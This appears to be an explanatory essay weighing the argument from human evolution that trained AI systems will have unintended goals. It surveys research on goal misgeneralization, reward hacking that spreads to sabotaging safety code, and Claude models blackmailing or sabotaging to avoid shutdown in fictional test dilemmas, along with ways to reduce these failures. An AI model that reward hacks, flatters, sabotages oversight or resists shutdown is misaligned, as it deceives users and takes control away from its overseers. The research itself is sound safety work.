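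A theorem about stable goals would have to specify these details for a particular kind of genome or network. It would also need to define a goal in terms of how the system chooses its actions, not just its responses. Both requirements also apply to training by gradient descent when the error depends only on a network's outputs.

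## What human evolution suggests about the goals of trained AI systems

Theorems about performance leave a system's goals open, so people who want to predict the goals of AI systems often turn to the one search that has already produced general agents without any designer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known argument of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". It has four steps:

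1. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, which is roughly how well they pass on their genes.
2. Humans mostly want other things, and some of these now reduce their fitness, such as sex with contraception.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection, because both keep whatever inner mechanisms happen to produce the right behaviour.
4. So a trained AI system will probably want something other than what its developers trained it for.

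The contraception example appeared before the book in the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which discusses why a process that selects only for fitness would create brains that invent condoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the mismatch in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have understood what winter is, so they evolved an urge to hoard nuts. Human ancestors likewise needed a healthy diet before they knew anything about nutrition. Genes that made sugar taste good were much easier for natural selection to find than genes that encoded a concept of healthy food. The taste for sugar worked as a proxy for nutrition until people became clever enough to make sweets.

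Yudkowsky and Soares think the same thing is already happening in language models. Training often rewarded models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter. The training data is also consistent with two different goals: doing what really helps people and doing what makes people say they were helped. They expect such goals to diverge further as systems become more intelligent and have more options.

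A single example, such as human evolution, can show that optimising a system for something doesn't guarantee that the system will have it as a goal. But human evolution can show that trained AI systems will probably have the wrong goals only if it resembles AI training in the ways that matter, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

### Did humans fail at fitness?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success by evolution's standard, because only the fitness score matters and, with billions of people alive, the human score is close to an all-time high. Evolution didn't make people think about fitness all day because that would probably have been a poor design.

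*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the premise with a thought experiment. Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. If fitness were your goal, you would think this a wonderful offer, but most people would find it horrifying.

The first essay is about performance and the second is about goals, so both can be right. The high score is reassuring only if it will last when circumstances change, and the evidence on that is mixed. There are more people than ever, but birth rates in most rich countries are now too low to sustain their populations without immigration.

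Another objection is that selection could not have made people want genetic fitness. Selection can only act on differences between individuals, and none of our distant ancestors had the concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have cared about it more than others did. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as honesty and human welfare from its training text, and later training can give it goals based on them.

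Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a system can understand something without wanting it. It can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and it can imitate friendliness without being friendly. The reply is correct, but the objection still weakens the analogy. Training might produce the goal in question and evolution could not have, so evolution's failure is poor evidence about how often training will fail.

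Fitness is also an unusually changeable target, since the traits that improve it depend on climate, food and rivals. An engineer can reward the same thing throughout training, but developers of language models first train a model to predict text, then to please human raters, and then to pass automatic tests.

### Evolution shaped learners

The third premise, that gradient descent resembles natural selection, has drawn the most detailed criticism. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that selection acts on people's values only indirectly, through genes that set up the brain's learning process and the reward circuitry that makes some experiences reinforcing. The person then learns values over a lifetime. Even if a brain updates itself only twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one small adjustment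 to the gene pool. Evolution also can't correct a person's learning when they start to acquire values that reduce fitness. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the acting network itself, so developers can correct what it is learning during training.

Pope concludes that ancestral humans and modern humans are separate training runs. People who use contraception learned their values in the modern world, rather than learning them on the savannah and then moving to a city. The difference between ancestral and modern behaviour is therefore no guide to how much a finished AI system's behaviour will change when it leaves training.

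This seems right about values that people acquire, such as an ambition to become a pianist, but it is less convincing about the taste for sugar. The genes behind that taste spread in one environment and now operate in another, so the taste is a real case of a proxy that stopped working.

AI training can also have two levels. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and then use it to score the language model's answers, much as reward circuitry scores a person's experiences. A flaw in the reward model can shape the language model's goals. But developers can inspect the results and retrain the reward model, whereas evolution couldn't revise a person's reward circuitry in this way during their lifetime.

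Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and AI training differ a great deal, but think the differences make good goals less likely in AI. Llama 3.1, a language model they discuss, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome. Because the genome is so small, natural selection had to find compact solutions, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is partly why people can be sincere friends. The genome had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, and making people good friends was a simple way to make them seem like it. A large network has room for vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it could learn to seem friendly without becoming a sincere friend.

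The extra room could also help, because developers can use it to teach the behaviour they want in much more detail than genes could specify. The difference in size alone does not show which effect is larger.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope considers a person's learning more informative about AI than the evolution of the species, although he adds that it takes very little to be more informative than evolution. Byrnes also prefers to compare a training run with learning in a single lifetime. Training and lifetime learning both directly change the system that acts. There are also billions of people to study, and researchers can experiment on how they learn, whereas humans evolved only once, long ago.

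People tend to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs, for example, would be unlikely to wipe them out after gaining enormous power. But people don't usually make reward itself their goal. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a member of their family. If AI systems learn in a similar way, their goals, including any mistakes in them, should be recognisably related to what developers rewarded.

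One weakness of comparing AI training to human learning is that all human learners start with similar reward circuitry. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't grow up with human values, even though they share many of a child's experiences. Human learning could therefore produce familiar values largely because of what evolution built in, and a network has no such circuitry unless its training supplies an equivalent.

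### The breeder's advantage

Breeders decide which animals reproduce and how they live, and change what they select for if they don't like the offspring. Natural selection and human childhood involve less of this control and correction. Human Progress describes AI systems as domesticated in this sense, since the pressures on them come from designers, consumers and regulators.

The comparison between evolution and AI training looks more encouraging when the example is dogs. People turned wolves into animals that seldom attack humans unprovoked, and many of the exceptions belong to breeds that people selected for aggression. Humans, however, evolved without anyone watching for unwanted goals.

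AI developers can do some of this watching and correcting automatically. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude found fixes for all ten that did not reduce the models' capabilities.

Defenders of the evolution argument answer that selection controls only what the selector can see. A tiger is bright orange to us, but its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so the colour does the tiger no harm. Benchmarks also miss things, and the Anthropic result covers only failures that someone had found a way to measure. Even when breeders know exactly which trait they want, selecting for it can bring unwanted ones. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

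Defenders add that dog breeders started with an animal whose behaviour people knew and whose variation had limits, whereas networks may vary in ways nobody has thought to check. Developers are also losing the ability to check a model by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a developer who sees good behaviour may have less evidence of the reasons for it.

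The hardest problem for the breeding comparison is what happens after selection ends. A family dog has never had power over its owners, and nobody knows what it would do with it. Developers can't safely give an AI system real control over a country to see how it behaves, and a capable system may recognise that a simulated test isn't real. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

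Breeding still seems a better model of AI development than natural selection, because developers choose the training data and respond to failures. On this model, the outcome depends on how well their tests cover the situations that will matter. That is a more specific concern than the claim that optimising for a goal never produces a system that has that goal.

### Where learning theory bears on the argument

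When comparing gradient descent with natural selection, learning theory can only help with what each can learn. It gives no reason to expect a trained system to acquire the goal "help the user" rather than "please the user" when both earn the same reward.

We can't tell which goal training will find by counting the goals that fit the training data, because a network's inductive bias favours some of the functions that fit, apparently including relatively simple ones. People sometimes argue that training will almost certainly find a wrong goal, since far more goals fit the data than the developers have in mind. The same reasoning would imply that a network trained on photographs of dogs can't recognise a new dog, but networks do recognise new dogs.

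A preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal, because "do what the raters approve of" might be simpler for a network to represent than "do what is good for the user". Researchers have to train systems and test them in new situations to find out which goals training favours.

### A stable but wrong goal

The classic experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

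In training, getting the coin and going to the end of the level had earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, so even a small difference in reward helped. The agents kept both their abilities and their goal in the new levels, which shows that a trained agent can have a stable goal that its designers did not intend.

CoinRun agents are far simpler than language models, which have a lot of knowledge from pretraining. More recent experiments show that this knowledge can change what a model learns from the same rewards.

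### When cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked.

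Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

The researchers could prevent most of this spread by changing the instructions the model saw during training. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in almost every case, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The tasks and rewards were the same, and the model behaved nearly the same way in training but very differently elsewhere. This is direct evidence that rewarded behaviour does not determine a model's wider aims.

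Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with deliberate alignment training. They first trained the models on synthetic documents about a specification of how the model should behave. This changed the models' inductive bias, so two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed.

### Alignment training that carries over

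Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goal or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases on average. They then trained it on different sets of examples:

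| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas and explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with the same kind of explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

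Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, yet these examples worked as well as a set 28 times as large. Their effectiveness depended on careful explanations. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why), the model misbehaved in 19% of cases.

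The model trained on the advice examples also scored best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on scenarios similar to a test can thus hide a problem without removing it, which supports the defenders' warning about what breeders don't see.

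Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in that kind of story. Much of that comes from science fiction. Claude misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which supports this view. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

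The effect of the name is a reason to doubt how stable the trained values are. If a system behaves well partly because it identifies with a particular character, its behaviour may change when it stops identifying with that character. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks.

### Does good behaviour survive further training?

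Kutasov and colleagues also trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. The versions first trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the values the researchers wanted to preserve.

OpenAI's results were less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, it made no substantial difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that the effects of this kind of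 training don't always last.

In a December 2026 update, Lindsey takes a similar view of Anthropic's own models, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of *Teaching Claude Why* is compatible with this, because the obvious first attempt barely worked and the best methods came from repeated attempts to improve the data.

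A harder test of stability would be further training that rewards something contrary to the goal. Kutasov and colleagues did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating, and they had no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models become more capable.
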